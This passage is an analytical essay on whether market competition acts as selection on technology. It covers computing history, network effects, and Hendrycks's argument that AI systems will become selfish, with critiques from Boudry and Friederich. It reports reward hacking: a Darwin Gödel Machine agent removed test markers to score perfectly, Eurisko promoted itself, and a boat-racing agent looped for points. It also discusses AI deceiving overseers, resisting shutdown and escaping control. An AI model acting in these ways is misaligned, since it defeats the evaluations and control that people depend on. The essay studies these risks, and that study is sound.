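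Schmookler tested this by counting American patents for machinery and other capital goods by the industry that would use them. In up to 23 industries between 1936 and 1950, investment by the using industry accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in patent numbers. An industry that invested twice as much attracted about twice as many inventions. When he grouped patents by the industry that produced them, sales accounted for only about 43% of it. He thought scientific knowledge gave some industries, such as chemicals and electronics, an advantage in inventing, while demand determined what the inventions were for.

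Schmookler's sample was small and leaned towards older industries such as lumber and clothing, so Scherer repeated the test with patents from 443 large corporations. Four students read and classified 15,112 patents, and Scherer used the 8,875 whose inventions had one to three identifiable industries of use. Across 245 manufacturing industries, investment accounted for 54% of the variation in capital-goods patents, which was well below Schmookler's figures but still substantial. For inventions in industrial materials, the using industry's purchases accounted for only 15% of the variation.

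Neither result shows whether demand or invention came first. The link in Scherer's data was strongest for investment in 1974, about when the inventors were at work, and he suggested that they may have anticipated demand. But an industry can also invest because a new machine looks promising, in which case the invention creates the demand.

Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) raised a different objection in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*. They reviewed studies of innovation in individual firms, many of which had concluded that market demand drives innovation, and argued that the studies used "demand" too loosely to test this claim. Economists define demand as the relation between price and the quantity people will buy, but the researchers often counted any need that an innovation met. People have endless needs and every successful product meets one of them, so every success seemed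 to confirm the theory. The researchers also failed to distinguish a rise in demand from a fall in cost, which lets a firm sell more even if buyers' tastes and incomes stay the same.

The objection is weaker against Schmookler, who measured investment independently of the inventions' success. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, judged the evidence on market demand and technological change inconclusive overall. Demand seems to explain where inventors direct their effort better than what they achieve. For example, governments were paying for machine translation in the 1950s, but it took decades to work well.

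Mowery and Rosenberg's point also applies to AI. Saying that a chatbot succeeded because users wanted flattery explains little if its success is the only evidence that they wanted it. The explanation needs separate evidence, such as an experiment that varies the amount of flattery while holding price and quality constant.

### Food webs and trade webs

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, argued that whether competition breeds aggression depends on the rules. They compared biological ecosystems with markets to work out how programs in a large computer system should compete for resources.

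In a food web, prey resist being eaten, so predators evolve better teeth and prey evolve better armour, which uses up resources on both sides. Trees are in a similar arms race, growing huge trunks to reach light that they could have shared at ground level. In a market with secure ownership, goods change hands only if both sides agree. Producers look for customers, whereas prey avoid predators. Producers still compete with each other, and some lose badly, but they compete to offer customers a better deal.

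Miller and Drexler made this argument for an idealised market. It requires that participants own their resources, that nobody may seize those resources by force, and that nobody may use another seller's trademark, since a seller who can be impersonated cannot build a reputation. They could think of no rule that would exclude fraud altogether, so they relied on wary buyers who check what they get, take their business elsewhere if it is bad, and warn others. Agencies that test products can make this cheaper. A companion paper, *Markets and Computation*, likewise attributes the spread of cooperation in markets to the suppression of force and the protection of trademarks.

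They thought the contrast also holds for real markets, but their evidence was thin. They observed that ecology textbooks draw food webs while economics textbooks draw networks of trade. Yet cooperation is common in nature without property law. Most land plants, for example, supply sugars to fungi that supply them with minerals. The argument does show that competition need not reward predation if the rules make voluntary exchange the only way to gain resources.

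Chatbot markets meet some of these conditions better than others. Companies own their servers and their names, and courts protect both. Buyers find it harder to be wary, because checking an answer can take as much work as finding it. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, where nobody checked, accuracy fell to 10% without any force or theft. Miller and Drexler themselves describe the profit motive as doing what people will pay for, but cheating them if one's reputation will not suffer. They add, much as Alchian did, that selection favours firms that act this way whether or not their managers have that motive.

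Miller and Drexler imagined a "direct market" that went further than any market in which people buy software. In human markets, money goes to the person or firm that holds a good idea, not to the idea itself. In a direct market, a successful program could use its earnings to buy more processing power and make copies of itself with small variations. They saw this as an advantage because success would lead to more copies without delay, though they noted that the direct market would resemble a biological ecosystem more than a human market does in this respect. Buyers would still decide which programs earned money, but a program that could copy itself without an owner's consent would fail the reproduction test for domestication, even if it traded honestly.

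### The speed and risk of directed change

Miller and Drexler also described a failure in a program that had no market. The program, Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, evolved rules of thumb for solving problems. Some rules rated how interesting others were, and highly rated rules received more computing time. One rule reached the top rating by listing itself as a creator of whatever the other rules rated highly. Lenat dealt with this by placing some rules where the program could not change them. Miller and Drexler suggested making rules pay each other in a fixed currency, so that a group that produced nothing of use to outsiders would go broke.

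*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* gives a mathematical account of how quickly such directed change can work, and of how it can fail. In its model, each individual takes one of two actions. In each generation chance decides which action succeeds, and individuals that took the other one leave no offspring. A population grows fastest when the share taking each action matches the probability that it will succeed. In the paper's simulations, that probability rises from 40% to 60% for one of the actions, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. The error that remains in the population's average behaviour is

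(1 − q)(f − p)

where q is the share of individuals in the lineage that was adapted from the start, f is the behaviour of everyone else and p is the best behaviour. Selection works by increasing q. Learning and search work by moving f towards p, much as developers do when they redesign a product.

In the simulations, a population evolving by selection alone took about 145 generations to recover 99% of the growth it was losing. When individuals also learned, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing the improvement on, it took 22. In the agent-directed version, individuals also tried out a variant of their behaviour before learning, which reduced the time to 6.2 generations. With ten variants to choose from, it took 3.9.

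The ranking depends partly on assuming, in this part of the model, that learning always moves in the right direction and that selection starts from a very rare type. If learning closed less than about 8% of the gap per generation, selection alone would be faster in the long run. Still, the comparison shows why redesign can matter more than the growth and decline of existing products.

In the model's next case, the evaluator aims at the wrong target. Individuals converge on that target, and trying more variants gets them there sooner. Their measured performance keeps improving while their real performance settles below the best possible level. The paper's practical example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test for false claims about tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

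Selection can eventually correct the evaluator's error in the model, because it depends on actual offspring rather than the evaluator's judgment. But this can be extremely slow when the target is nearly right. Suppose the evaluator aims at 55% when the best figure is 60%. By the paper's formulas, the well-adapted lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population, compared with about 115 if the others had stayed at 40%. Correction takes longer because a smaller error does less harm in each generation, which gives better-adapted rivals less of an advantage.

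In a market, even this slow correction is uncertain. The model assumes that selection favours the behaviour that is truly best, but market selection favours what is profitable. If a developer's tests score flattery as helpfulness, competition will correct the error only if flattery loses the developer money.

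## What buyers selected in the history of computing

Computing has had paying customers for more than a century, and many of them were not consumers or ordinary businesses. When electronic computers appeared in the 1940s, the usual American customer was the federal government, which wanted them to design nuclear weapons and track enemy bombers.

### Computers and chips for the Cold War

According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, the government provided roughly three quarters of the field's funding between 1945 and 1960. The army paid for ENIAC, the country's first electronic digital computer, whose first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Federal contracts covered more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and still covered about 35% in 1963.

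These customers often decided what the machine should be made of. In 1955 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore commissioned a computer called LARC and required bidders to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes. A buyer who writes the specification resembles Darwin's methodical breeder, who selects with a goal in mind.

Military needs also determined how computers stored data. Whirlwind, a computer project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began in 1944 as part of a navy flight simulator, which had to respond to a pilot without delay. Memory that stored data as sound pulses in mercury was too slow, and memory based on electrostatic tubes was expensive and unreliable. The engineers therefore developed magnetic-core memory, which stores each bit in a tiny magnetic ring. The navy was about to cut most of the project's budget when the air force adopted the project for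 SAGE, a system that combined radar reports to track bombers. Within five years of its introduction in Whirlwind, core memory had replaced every other type, and it remained dominant until 1973.

SAGE may not have served its buyer, the air force, well. It worked, but it cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion, and by the time the air force finished installing it in 1963, missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat. Others gained more from it. IBM earned over $500 million from building 56 computers for SAGE, and the technology contributed to SABRE, the airline reservation system that IBM marketed in 1964.

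The integrated circuit, which puts several electronic components on one piece of silicon, depended even more on government buyers at first. Early ones were slow and cost many times as much as the separate transistors they replaced. Aerospace and military systems were among the few uses in which small size and low power consumption made up for these drawbacks, according to *1962*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's history of semiconductors. In a demonstration for the air force, 587 integrated circuits did the work of 8,500 transistors and other components.

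Each guidance computer for the Apollo moon missions used about 4,000 integrated circuits, and the programme used 200,000 in total. EEJournal reports that the computer's designers paid $43.50 apiece for their first hundred in February 1962 and $29.10 apiece for the next order in April. By 1965 the Minuteman II missile had replaced Apollo as the largest user of the circuits. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* reproduces the economist Richard Nelson's figures for American shipments, some of which appear below.

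| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Shipments to federal government ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% |

Government purchases rose throughout this period, but private ones rose faster. Large government orders had helped lower the cost of making circuits, so businesses could now afford a product they would not have paid for in 1962.

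Without the government, commercial buyers might have adopted digital technology later. Telephone equipment is a rough comparison, because AT&T did most of its research for civilian customers. Its long-distance lines stayed analogue through the 1950s, although its laboratories were developing digital systems. But AT&T was a near-monopoly with an expensive network already in place, so its reliance on civilian customers may not have caused the delay.

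### More computation for the money

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus measured how much more computation buyers could get for their money. He compared 253 devices with arithmetic by hand. His unit of computing power roughly matches a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. For later machines, he linked this unit to tests of more complex tasks. After inflation, the cost of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

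Almost all of the fall in the cost of computing came after the Second World War. Nordhaus's logarithmic rates convert to a fall of about 31% a year from 1945 to 1980 and about 47% a year after that. At the later rate, the cost halves every 13 months.

Nordhaus's series is strong evidence that buyers got more of what they were paying for, but it also shows that having customers was not enough for rapid improvement. Makers produced about 780,000 calculating machines between 1911 and 1920, and offices had good reason to choose the fastest, since a clerk with a Burroughs adding machine could add a column of figures about six times as fast as one without. Yet costs fell by only a few per cent a year at most before the 1940s. Nordhaus's best estimate for the break in the trend is 1944, when engineers were turning to electronics, largely at public expense. In terms of the Price equation, buyers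 were selecting throughout, and the great improvement came through redesign, once engineers had better materials to work with.

Ease of use mattered as well as speed. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120. Nordhaus doubts that average abacus users would have had anything like this advantage, because an abacus is hard to use well. An office that bought calculators did not need exceptionally skilled operators.

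Nordhaus's index has two main weaknesses. It does not weight tasks by economic importance, so a test of personal computers may include quantum physics calculations that families don't run. It also leaves out software and input devices, which account for much of what people get from a computer. He thinks the index probably understates progress, since many of today's tasks could not have been done at any price a century ago.

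Even so, users may not benefit in proportion to the computation they buy. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended the work to 2022, using data on processor chips instead of whole computers. Its average rates, converted to ordinary percentages, imply that the cost of computation fell by about 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% a year over the next decade and only 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. Productivity growth in many countries slowed in the mid-2000s, while computation was still getting much cheaper. Coyle and Hampton conclude that firms lacked the skills and organisation to use computing power well, and that a shortage of computing power did not hold productivity back.

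People who bought graphics processors to make their games run more smoothly helped pay for the development of machine learning hardware without intending to. Engineers designed these chips to draw video, above all for games, and AI researchers began using them widely around 2010. The cost of computation on the chips was still falling by about 17% a year between 2015 and 2022.

### Disk drives and the best customers

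A firm's customers sometimes steer it away from what later customers will want. Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, studied hard disk drive makers to find out why apparently well-managed companies lost their lead when technology changed. By Christensen's count, 17 firms made disk drives in 1976, and by 1995 all except IBM's operation had failed or been acquired.

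The leading firms innovated well when their customers asked for it, developing difficult new components that let a drive of the usual size store more. They did much worse with smaller drives, which at first were inferior by the measures existing customers used. According to Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), a typical 8-inch drive for a minicomputer in 1981 held 60 megabytes at $50 per megabyte, while the new 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes at $200 per megabyte. Minicomputer makers had no reason to want the smaller drive, but it fitted into a desktop computer.

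Christensen and Bower trace the leaders' failure to the way firms allocate money and staff. Managers backed projects aimed at powerful customers because these promised sales. A drive with no customers yet had few supporters inside the company, even when the company's own engineers had built it. Bower and Christensen (1995) write that customers "wield extraordinary power in directing a company's investments".

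New firms sold the small drives to makers of new kinds of computer, then improved them faster than customers' needs grew. Suppose a small drive stores a quarter of what the mainstream customer needs. If its capacity grows by 50% a year and the customer's needs grow by 25%, the gap closes by a factor of 1.2 each year, and the small drive is good enough after about seven and a half years. The mainstream customer may then prefer it because it is smaller and uses less power. By then the new firms have years of experience making it.

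The historian Jill Lepore attacked this account in her New Yorker article *The Disruption Machine* (2014). She challenged Christensen's treatment of Seagate, a maker of 5.25-inch drives that he presented as a typical victim because it had been slow to sell 3.5-inch ones. According to her figures, quoted in Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds*, Seagate's sales doubled to $2.4 billion between 1989 and 1990, and it was the largest company in the industry in 1997, when his book came out. Most of the newcomers he had celebrated no longer existed. Slate (2014) judged this rereading of his cases the most compelling part of her article.

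Christensen's own count partly supports her. Of 129 firms that entered the industry after 1976, 109 had failed by 1995. The near-total loss of the older firms is less striking when more than four in five newcomers also failed. The older firms may have failed as much because the industry was so difficult as because they listened to their customers.

The wider theory also has little statistical support. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, found that researchers had published few quantitative tests. Those tests failed to confirm the theory and suggested that most managers respond effectively to disruptive threats. Christensen answered that the statistical measures were too crude and that closer study of cases supported his theory.

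Much of this dispute is about which companies survived. Nobody disputes that small drives replaced large ones, whether the maker was a newcomer or, like Seagate, an established firm that arrived late. Because some firms could sell to a new group of customers without the old group's approval, users of portable computers got drives that the mainframe and desktop makers of the day would never have ordered.

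### When an early lead decides

Disk-drive buyers could choose a drive without caring much what others had bought. Many other computing products have network effects, which the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled in a 1989 article. In his model, two kinds of buyer arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Each kind prefers a different technology, but a technology also becomes more valuable as more people use it.

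In a small invented example, engineers value technology A at 10 and technology B at 5, while accountants value A at 6 and B at 8. Each existing user of a technology adds 1 to its value for the next buyer, and each buyer is equally likely to be an engineer or an accountant.

1. At first, engineers buy A and accountants buy B, so the lead changes hands by chance.
2. If A gets three users ahead, an accountant values it at 6 plus the lead of 3, which beats 8. From then on everyone buys A.
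3. If B gets six users ahead, an engineer values it at 5 plus 6, which beats 10. From then on everyone buys B.
4. Starting level, the chance that A gets three ahead before B gets six ahead is 6/(3 + 6), or two thirds.

A is the better technology for this population, with an average value of 8 before counting other users, compared with 6.5 for B. B still takes over the market one time in three, even though no buyer makes a mistake. If existing users added nothing to a technology's value, engineers would keep buying A, accountants would keep buying B, and early luck would make no difference.

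The economic historian Paul David had already proposed a real example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The QWERTY keyboard dates from the 1870s and, by the usual account, helped to stop the type bars of typewriters from jamming. Offices then wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to train on the layout that most offices had. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited navy experiments from the 1940s suggesting that Dvorak's layout made typists so much faster that retraining them would pay for itself within about ten days. Few offices switched, and computers still use QWERTY although they have no type bars.

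Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that David's evidence was poor. Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his layout, appears to have run the navy experiments himself. In a 1956 government study, Earle Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout and gave ten QWERTY typists extra practice. He found no case for switching. Liebowitz and Margolis also cited ergonomic studies in which Dvorak's advantage was only a few per cent. If that is right, offices that stayed with QWERTY lost little. The keyboard is still good evidence that a standard can outlast the reason for it, but it does little to show that buyers were locked into a much worse layout.

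They also objected more generally that someone who owns a better technology can pay people to adopt it early. In the example above, even if the first three buyers were all accountants, A's owner could win them over with discounts of just over 2, just over 1 and a token amount, and the market would then settle on A. This works if the owner can see what is at stake and can afford the discounts. But B's owner can offer discounts too, and the market may then settle on the technology whose owner has more money instead of the better one.

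An early lead can also help a good technology. The first users of ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department, were mostly researchers, and the department encouraged them to adopt common standards and share them freely. Their choices shaped the network that everyone else later joined, and the National Research Council credits them with giving the Internet Protocol an important lead over rival ways of sending data between networks.

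The programmer Richard Gabriel suggested that a product might also win without being the best because it is easier to copy. His essay, widely known as "Worse Is Better", dates from around 1990 and compares two schools of software design. Designers of what he called the MIT school wanted a program to be correct, complete and simple to use, even if that made it hard to build. Designers of the New Jersey school, named after the home of Bell Laboratories, put ease of building first and accepted some faults.

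Gabriel illustrated this with an interruption that arrives while the operating system is in the middle of a long task for a program. In the MIT solution, the system backs out, deals with the interruption and resumes the task without affecting the program. Unix, the operating system from Bell Laboratories, stopped the task and reported an error, so every programmer had to write code to check for the error and try again. That made Unix easier to write and to move to new machines. In Gabriel's account, Unix and the programming language C spread because they ran acceptably on almost any computer, and their large number of users then attracted the work needed to improve them.

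The origins of Unix fit his account fairly well. Unix grew out of Multics, a system that MIT, General Electric and Bell Laboratories built to let many people share one mainframe. Bell Laboratories pulled out in 1969, when it realised that a commercial product was still years away. According to the National Research Council, Kenneth Thompson, Dennis Ritchie and other Bell researchers had become frustrated with the complexity of Multics, and they then wrote Unix, which was much simpler but kept many of the same ideas. Unix ran on minicomputers, which were cheaper than the mainframes with special memory hardware that Multics needed.

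But Unix had advantages besides simplicity. A 1956 antitrust settlement kept AT&T, which owned Bell Laboratories, out of the computer business, so it licensed Unix to universities for low fees and included the source code. Students learned the system and took it with them to their employers. Gabriel also had a stake in the argument, since he had founded a company that sold Lisp, a language of the MIT school. He later doubted his own thesis and published a rebuttal under a pen name.

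Users gained a system that they could afford and change, some years before anyone could have sold them a better one. They also took on risks that were hard to see at the time. C relies on programmers to check that data fits in the memory reserved for it, and they often fail to do so. Worms have exploited this weakness since 1988. A university choosing an operating system in the 1970s could easily compare prices, but had little reason to think about attacks over a network that hardly existed.

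### Web browsers

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) uses web browsers to show that evolution does not need biology. Simple early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator gave way to more capable ones. Features such as tabs and pop-up blockers drew users to Google's Chrome, and Hendrycks compares each download to propagation. He says that Microsoft's monopoly helped Internet Explorer for a time, but that people stopped using it as it became slow, insecure and incompatible with many sites. Microsoft itself eventually built its new browser, Edge, on the technology behind Chrome.

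The outline is right, but it overstates how much users' judgment of features mattered. Navigator was the leading browser in 1996, and Netscape charged businesses for it. Microsoft made Internet Explorer free and included it with Windows, which ran on most personal computers. Microsoft's contracts stopped computer makers from removing Internet Explorer, and its deals with internet providers such as America Online kept Navigator from many of their customers. In 1997 a Microsoft manager wrote that it would be very hard to gain users on the merits of the next version alone, and that using Windows would be more important. By the early 2000s, over 90% of users had Internet Explorer.

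The US government sued Microsoft in 1998. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld the finding that the company had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by restricting computer makers and partly by leaving Internet Explorer off the list of programs users could remove. The court rejected an order to split the company, and the case ended in a settlement.

Merit played some part in Internet Explorer's rise. Liebowitz and Margolis argued in *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (1999) that software, including browsers, generally gained users when magazine reviewers rated it above its rivals. Many reviewers considered Internet Explorer as good as Navigator by its third and fourth versions. Because it improved while Microsoft was bundling it with Windows, we can't determine from market shares alone how much the improvement and the bundling each contributed.

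Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001 and did not release version 7 until 2006. For five years most people used a browser that hardly improved, and they had little to gain by complaining, because it came with the computer and cost nothing extra. Its rivals Opera and Mozilla's Firefox offered tabs and pop-up blocking years before Chrome appeared in 2008, and Chrome did not support extensions until more than a year after its launch. Google largely adopted these features from other browsers, although Hendrycks presents them as features that Chrome developed. Microsoft released the final version of Internet Explorer in 2013, not in 2022 as he states, and ended support for most users in 2022.

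Chrome was fast, and many people chose it deliberately. Google also advertised it on the most visited page on the web and had it preinstalled on most Android phones. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for requiring phone manufacturers that wanted its app store to install Chrome and its search app too. A few years earlier, the Commission had tried to reduce the advantage of preinstalled browsers by having Microsoft show European Windows users a screen that offered several browsers. Microsoft left the screen out of an update for 14 months and paid a €561 million fine in 2013.

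In 2021 Google paid other companies $26.3 billion, mainly to make its search engine the default in browsers and on phones, although users can change that setting in a few seconds. Few people pay for a browser, so advertising funds much of the competition between browsers.

Browsers from different companies also share code and ideas, so a browser's code can survive even if the browser itself doesn't succeed. Netscape lost the market, but it released its source code in 1998, and Firefox grew out of the resulting project. Chrome's original engine came from Apple's Safari, whose engineers had started with code from a browser that volunteers wrote for Linux.

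New programming languages have also often combined parts of several older ones. *Punctuated equilibrium in the large-scale evolution of programming languages* (Valverde and Solé, 2015) reconstructs their ancestry from records of which earlier languages influenced each new one. It found that new languages appeared in bursts, which it links to new technical and social uses. Its network measures influence on later designs, not sales or numbers of users, so it cannot show that the market picked the best languages. Lisp, for example, influenced later languages despite losing to C in most of the software business. Netscape's Brendan Eich borrowed from one of Lisp's dialects when he designed JavaScript in 1995, and every major browser now runs JavaScript.

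Nothing in this history suggests that selling computers or software gave them drives of their own. Internet Explorer came closest to looking selfish, because it spread to machines whose owners had not asked for it and was hard to remove, but Microsoft made it that way to protect Windows. These products could not pursue goals, so their record is weak evidence about systems that can. It is better evidence about who does the selecting. At different times, "the market" was a missile programme, a minicomputer maker and a phone company choosing a default, and their choices often determined what later users found already installed.

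## The argument that competition will make AI systems selfish

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that even a highly intelligent AI system would have no drive to dominate people. As Boudry and Friederich summarise the argument, humans have such drives because natural selection shaped them. Engineers build AI systems, so there is no reason to expect the same drives in them, and people who do are assuming that machines resemble humans. On this view, an intelligence might threaten us if it had evolved in a distant galaxy, but not if we had built it.

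Some critics reply that AI could be dangerous without having evolved, because staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Others reply that AI does evolve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in conversations recorded between 2016 and 2019 that natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first, unless people programmed them correctly. In 2023 Hendrycks developed this idea into a full argument.

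### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish AI

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so natural selection applies to them.
2. Competition between companies and between countries weakens safety measures and pushes people to hand more decisions to AI.
3. Natural selection may therefore become a dominant force in AI development, whatever developers intend.
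4. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the conditions under which it produces altruism will not hold between AI and people.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

Hendrycks expects that even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them, so the conclusion does not require every developer to be careless.

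Hendrycks has good reasons for thinking that Lewontin's conditions hold. Buyers have different needs, so an army and a marketing department will want different AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). He replaces inheritance with what he calls retention, which requires only that each version resemble earlier ones, so nothing has to reproduce. Some of the alchemists' ideas survived in chemistry because people taught them to each other, and what developers carry over from one model to the next also counts as retention.

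Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet these conditions. But a new model can generally resemble its predecessor without keeping a particular trait. A developer can reuse a model's design and most of its data and still train a successor that behaves quite differently, so selfishness in one generation need not carry over to the next.

Many of the traits that help an AI system spread are harmless, such as accuracy or a low price. Hendrycks worries that a system may also spread because it seems useful when it isn't, or because its owner would find it inconvenient to switch off. A company is more likely to keep a system it depends on for its daily operations than one it can easily do without.

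He also expects agents with weak rules to outperform agents with strict ones. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent to break the law only when this pays. The second agent has all the first agent's options, plus illegal ones. If g is the gain from an illegal shortcut, p the chance of detection and F the fine, the shortcut pays whenever g > pF. For example, if the gain is $10,000, the chance of detection is one in five and the fine is $30,000, the agent makes $4,000 on average. Doubling the fine turns this into an average loss of $2,000, so the looser rule no longer helps. Whether competition rewards weak constraints therefore depends partly on how well governments enforce the law.

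Hendrycks thinks selection could act very quickly, with millions or billions of AI generations in one human lifetime. That would require AI systems to produce their own successors with little human involvement, whereas developers now take months to prepare a release. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models an intermediate stage, in which programs determine how their descendants differ from them but people still control which ones succeed.

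### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls an AI system's behaviour selfish if it increases the system's own propagation at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. He gives examples from nature in which the animal doesn't need to know what its behaviour achieves. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it and become the fluke's next host. Male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals, which leads the mothers to mate sooner. These killings account for an estimated quarter of cub deaths.

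He applies the word "selfish" very widely to AI. It covers a system that pretends to be good until it is powerful enough to pursue its real goals, but also one that takes over a task and leaves workers jobless, or one that helps researchers build better models that people understand less well. The automatic telephone exchange would also count as selfish by this standard, because it replaced human operators.

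The broad definition makes it easier to show that selfish AI will spread, but much of what it covers is familiar economic harm. Humans would lose control of AI only through narrower kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving overseers or resisting shutdown. We can infer little about whether competition favours such behaviour from evidence that it favours labour-saving products. Hendrycks himself says that selfishness need not involve power-seeking or self-preservation. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is selfish in his sense, because its death helps to spread the genetic information it shares with the hive.

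### Kinship and reciprocity

Natural selection also produces altruism, so Hendrycks has to explain why AI systems would not become altruistic towards people. Animals often help others that may return the favour. He thinks such reciprocity would protect humans only while we have something to offer AI systems, and compares us to ravens, which people rarely cooperate with because there is little to gain.

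Animals also help their relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for such help can spread. The condition is

rb > c

where r is the relatedness of the two animals, b is the benefit to the one that receives help and c is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so an animal that gives up one offspring must enable its sibling to have more than two extra. Between an AI system and a person, r is effectively zero, and no benefit would be large enough. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his point stands. He adds that AI systems would be much closer kin to each other than to us, so kin selection might lead them to favour each other. Groups made up only of AI systems would also outcompete mixed groups once humans added nothing to them.

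He also does not trust greater intelligence to make AI moral. Intelligence would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them.

These arguments make it unlikely that AI systems left to evolve by themselves would become altruistic towards us. But sheepdogs obey shepherds who are not their kin, largely because people bred from obedient dogs. The closest equivalent to such breeding in Hendrycks's account is the training objective, the score that developers use to reward a system. He considers objectives useful but easy to exploit. In a boat-racing game, for example, an AI agent learned to circle and hit the same three targets because this earned more points than finishing the course. This is a good reason to distrust objectives, although the agent had learned to collect points and not to spread itself.

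### Breeding under pressure

In an appendix, Hendrycks explains why he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection. People do choose which AI systems to build, he says, but competition limits what they can choose. A developer that has to match its rivals will pick the model that keeps it competitive, even if it would prefer a safer one. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. He also thinks that a developer that selects against selfishness may just lose the market to more selfish systems from elsewhere, and that people may be unable to withdraw a system once they depend on it.

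He is right that a developer can have a choice in principle and very little in practice. However, competition between dairy farms forces farmers to breed cows for milk yield, so the traits that spread are those that raise yield, and cows have not become hungry for power. AI developers are under similar pressure to select for profit, so whether competition favors systems that deceive people or resist control depends on whether those traits earn more. They may in some markets and not in others.

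Boudry and Friederich mainly object that the argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Hendrycks argues that selection applies to AI by using a minimal sense of the term, which includes the breeding of sheep and dogs. But his examples of selection producing selfishness are flukes, lions and cuckoos, which evolved by blind selection, whereas breeding has often produced the opposite of selfishness.

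They argue that AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects that systems will die out if they don't do what we want, and that those that serve us slightly better will multiply.

This objection succeeds against the argument as Hendrycks states it. But people under pressure may still select for something harmful, and Boudry and Friederich use the history of other risky technologies to judge how likely that is.

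### Aircraft and reactors

Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Boudry and Friederich credit better engineering and regulation, but also customers' preference for safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Their other example is nuclear power. Some early critics predicted that companies rushing to build cheap reactors would let safety standards slip. Standards rose instead, and nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting accidents.

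These examples show that competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous. It is less clear that competition made either one safer. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers and makes headlines, so airlines have a strong commercial reason to avoid crashes. Nuclear plants need licences, and many belong to states or regulated monopolies, so their safety record is mainly evidence about regulation.

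Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear power. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on known failures such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI could help someone make a biological weapon or concentrate political power, or could itself seize computing resources. Boudry and Friederich expect this wide range of uses to bring many rounds of testing and many safety requirements, and see no reason why these would favour selfishness. Their view is reasonable for faults that testers can detect.

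A system that understood how people choose between models might hide its selfish aims so that people would choose it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this threatens to make the argument circular, because a system has selfish aims to hide only if it is already selfish. A Darwinian explanation would require each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

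The charge of circularity is fair when deception is used to explain where selfishness comes from. But if selfish aims arose for another reason, such as a flaw in training, deception could explain why selection failed to remove them. Deception can also arise without any aims, as it did in weeds that evolved to resemble crops.

Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist shutdown if the systems reproduced by themselves and competed for survival and resources over many generations. They can't rule out that someone will set up such a contest deliberately, or that AI systems will escape control through human error. They also accept that competition can produce results that no company intended. But they doubt that AI systems designing their own successors would bring back blind selection, because intelligent systems could plan what to change. They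 may be right, but planned evolution could still go badly for people if AI systems made the plans.

### Objections to the comparison with domestication

In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which fitness emerges from open competition. Boudry points out that, unlike Hendrycks, they do not claim AI already evolves in a truly Darwinian way. They think some development methods are moving closer to Darwinian evolution.

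Their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce successors. He is right that people controlled reproduction, but the agent that cheated on its test shows that they had less control over the results.

The *PNAS* paper also objects that Boudry and Friederich assume central control, although anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Boudry replies that breeding done by many separate people still counts as breeding, as it did with medieval crops.

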